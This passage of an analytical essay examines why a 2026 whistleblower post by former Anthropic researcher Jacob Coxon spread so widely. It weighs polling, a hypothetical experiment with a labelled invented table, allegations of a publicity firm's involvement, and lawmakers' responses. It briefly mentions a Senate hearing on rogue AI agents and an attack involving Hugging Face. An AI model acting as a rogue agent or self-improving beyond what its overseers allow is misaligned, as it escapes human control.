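Lichtenberg gives most of the credit to the public's mood, particularly anger about data centres. Polls by Gallup and others found that opinion on data centres moved from an even three-way split to majority opposition in February and March 2026, around the time Sharma resigned. By September, 64% of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Leike and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in 2023 to speak about the risks, issued their warnings before there was such anger. This explanation fits the order of events, but a handful of resignations is a tiny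 sample, and they differed in other ways, including their wording. Leike mostly criticised OpenAI's priorities, while Coxon told readers that their own lives were at stake.

Lichtenberg also mentions what Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep hearing it. A true claim can spread this way as easily as a false one, so 170 million views are not evidence either way about whether Coxon is right. The cascade could also have started with something trivial, such as which accounts shared the post first. One reader of a blog about the affair said that X had suggested Coxon as an account to follow, but people outside X don't know how much its feed promoted him.

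A daily poll that began in June would have helped, because the breach and the post were eight weeks apart. A jump in the second week of September would point to the post or the publicity around it, though it wouldn't separate the two. A randomised experiment could do better. Researchers would recruit people who had missed both stories and assign them at random to read about the breach, Coxon's thread, both or neither. In an invented result, the share who then call AI very important might be:

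| | Did not read the thread | Read the thread |
|---|---|---|
| Did not read about the breach | 20% | 23% |
| Read about the breach | 26% | 34% |

Here the thread adds 3 points for people who haven't read about the breach and 8 points for people who have, which would suggest that Coxon's timing made the difference. With 5,000 people in each group, that 5-point gap would have a margin of error of about 2.4 points. The researchers could also vary the description of the author, so that some people read that he gave up his shares and others that he kept them.

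By the end of September, researchers would have struggled to find Americans who followed the news and had missed both stories. X could have run the most realistic test by hiding the post from a random sample of users and surveying them a month later, much as Gauthier and colleagues compared people with different feeds. The hidden group would still have heard about Coxon on television, so the test would have measured only what the post added to the coverage.

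### Did a publicity firm help?

On 9 September Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out". Coxon replied, "Not at all." He gave the *Washington Post* a narrower denial, saying he had not worked with any organisations to promote his announcement before he posted it. The blogger Althouse (2026), who quotes this denial from the newspaper's article in *I'm real and these are my real beliefs*, noticed that it did not cover individuals or anything that happened afterwards. According to RedState, a conservative site, Coxon also acknowledged gathering about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post.

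On 24 September the technology publication Pirate Wires challenged these denials, reporting that DEY. Ideas + Influence, a communications firm, had worked with Coxon on media appearances. According to Asianet Newsable, the report was based on two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru. Coxon is not on its public list of clients, and neither he nor the firm immediately replied to Pirate Wires. Pirate Wires also wrote on X that, according to one source, the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. A forum user copied the X post in SmokingJoe's *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026).

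| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The *Wall Street Journal* published minutes before the post | Someone briefed the newspaper in advance, presumably Coxon | Whether anyone helped him do it |
| Staff of three AI policy groups shared the post within 15 minutes | They may have known it was coming | Who told them, since the group chat could account for it |
| The firm's email about an interview on 9 September | The firm was seeking publicity for him by about the day after the post | Whether it helped before the post, and who paid |
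| One source's claim about Soares's bookings | The firm knew roughly when Coxon would speak | Everything, if that one unnamed person is wrong |

If the email is genuine, "not at all" was misleading at best, because a firm that arranges someone's interviews is a third party. What Coxon told the *Washington Post* concerned only the period before the post, so the email doesn't contradict it. The claim about Soares would contradict it if Coxon was working with the firm by then, though Soares might have heard about the plan from a friend and told the firm. A statement from Coxon about when the firm first contacted him would settle most of this.

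Even if a firm booked every interview, that wouldn't explain the size of the audience, because the post had more than 100 million views before most of the interviews. The bookings could explain some of the television coverage, and so some of what lawmakers heard. A small, well-connected group probably helped the post spread, and something else probably spread it much further.

Some critics see a bigger scheme. The newsletter Amuse on X points out that Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is associated with a fund that supports two of the groups whose staff quickly shared the post, but it admits that no document shows him directing anyone. By contrast, Johnston (2026) argues in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups have been promoting the accusation that AI safety is a "psyop", though he accepts that well-funded groups on his own side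 deserve scepticism too.

### What lawmakers did

Lichtenberg lists four political reactions within about 48 hours, some of which are better evidence of the post's influence than others. Sanders's work on a bill to pause AI and a Labour MP's proposal to ban out-of-control models (presumably Sobel's bill) were under way before Coxon posted, and a former British Treasury minister's call for an international treaty may have been too. Cruz's remark is the strongest evidence because he has usually opposed strict rules for AI companies, but it doesn't commit him to anything.

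The post probably made lawmakers more willing to talk. Soares told New York magazine's Intelligencer, in remarks that Mowshowitz quotes, that he used to have to fight for their attention. Then, when he met one representative in Washington, about six members came through asking basic questions such as how much time was left. He had to find a conference room and leave the door open. Soares benefits from seeming in demand, but the members present could contradict the number and setting he gave. Sanders cited Coxon in a letter inviting senators to a private briefing on the dangers of AI.

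Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the American bill with Sanders, seems to have needed more than a tweet to persuade him that there was a problem. Yudkowsky and Soares's book had already done so, and the news gave him an occasion to act. This is what the fidelity model would predict of a long argument, but the evidence is a sympathetic writer's account of one politician.

The dispute over the publicity firm threatened to divide the parties. Althouse said it reminded her of climate change and that she hated to see AI become a contest between left and right. The Daily Wire commentary called the affair an "op" but said people should take the concerns seriously, and Senate Republicans didn't treat the concerns as a Democratic cause. In late September a Senate subcommittee held a hearing on rogue AI agents. The witnesses included Daniel Kokotajlo, who had been among the first to share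 Coxon's post.

An X user called Tenobrus watched the whole hearing and described it as "extremely bipartisan". Josh Hawley, a conservative Republican from Missouri, brought a slide about Hugging Face, and the other senators already knew the details of the attack. One asked whether Congress should make it illegal for AI systems to improve themselves. Tenobrus was delighted by this and is not a neutral observer, but the account suggests that the attack prompted most of the senators' questions. The hearing lasted about two and a half hours, and Mowshowitz found very little discussion of it on X.
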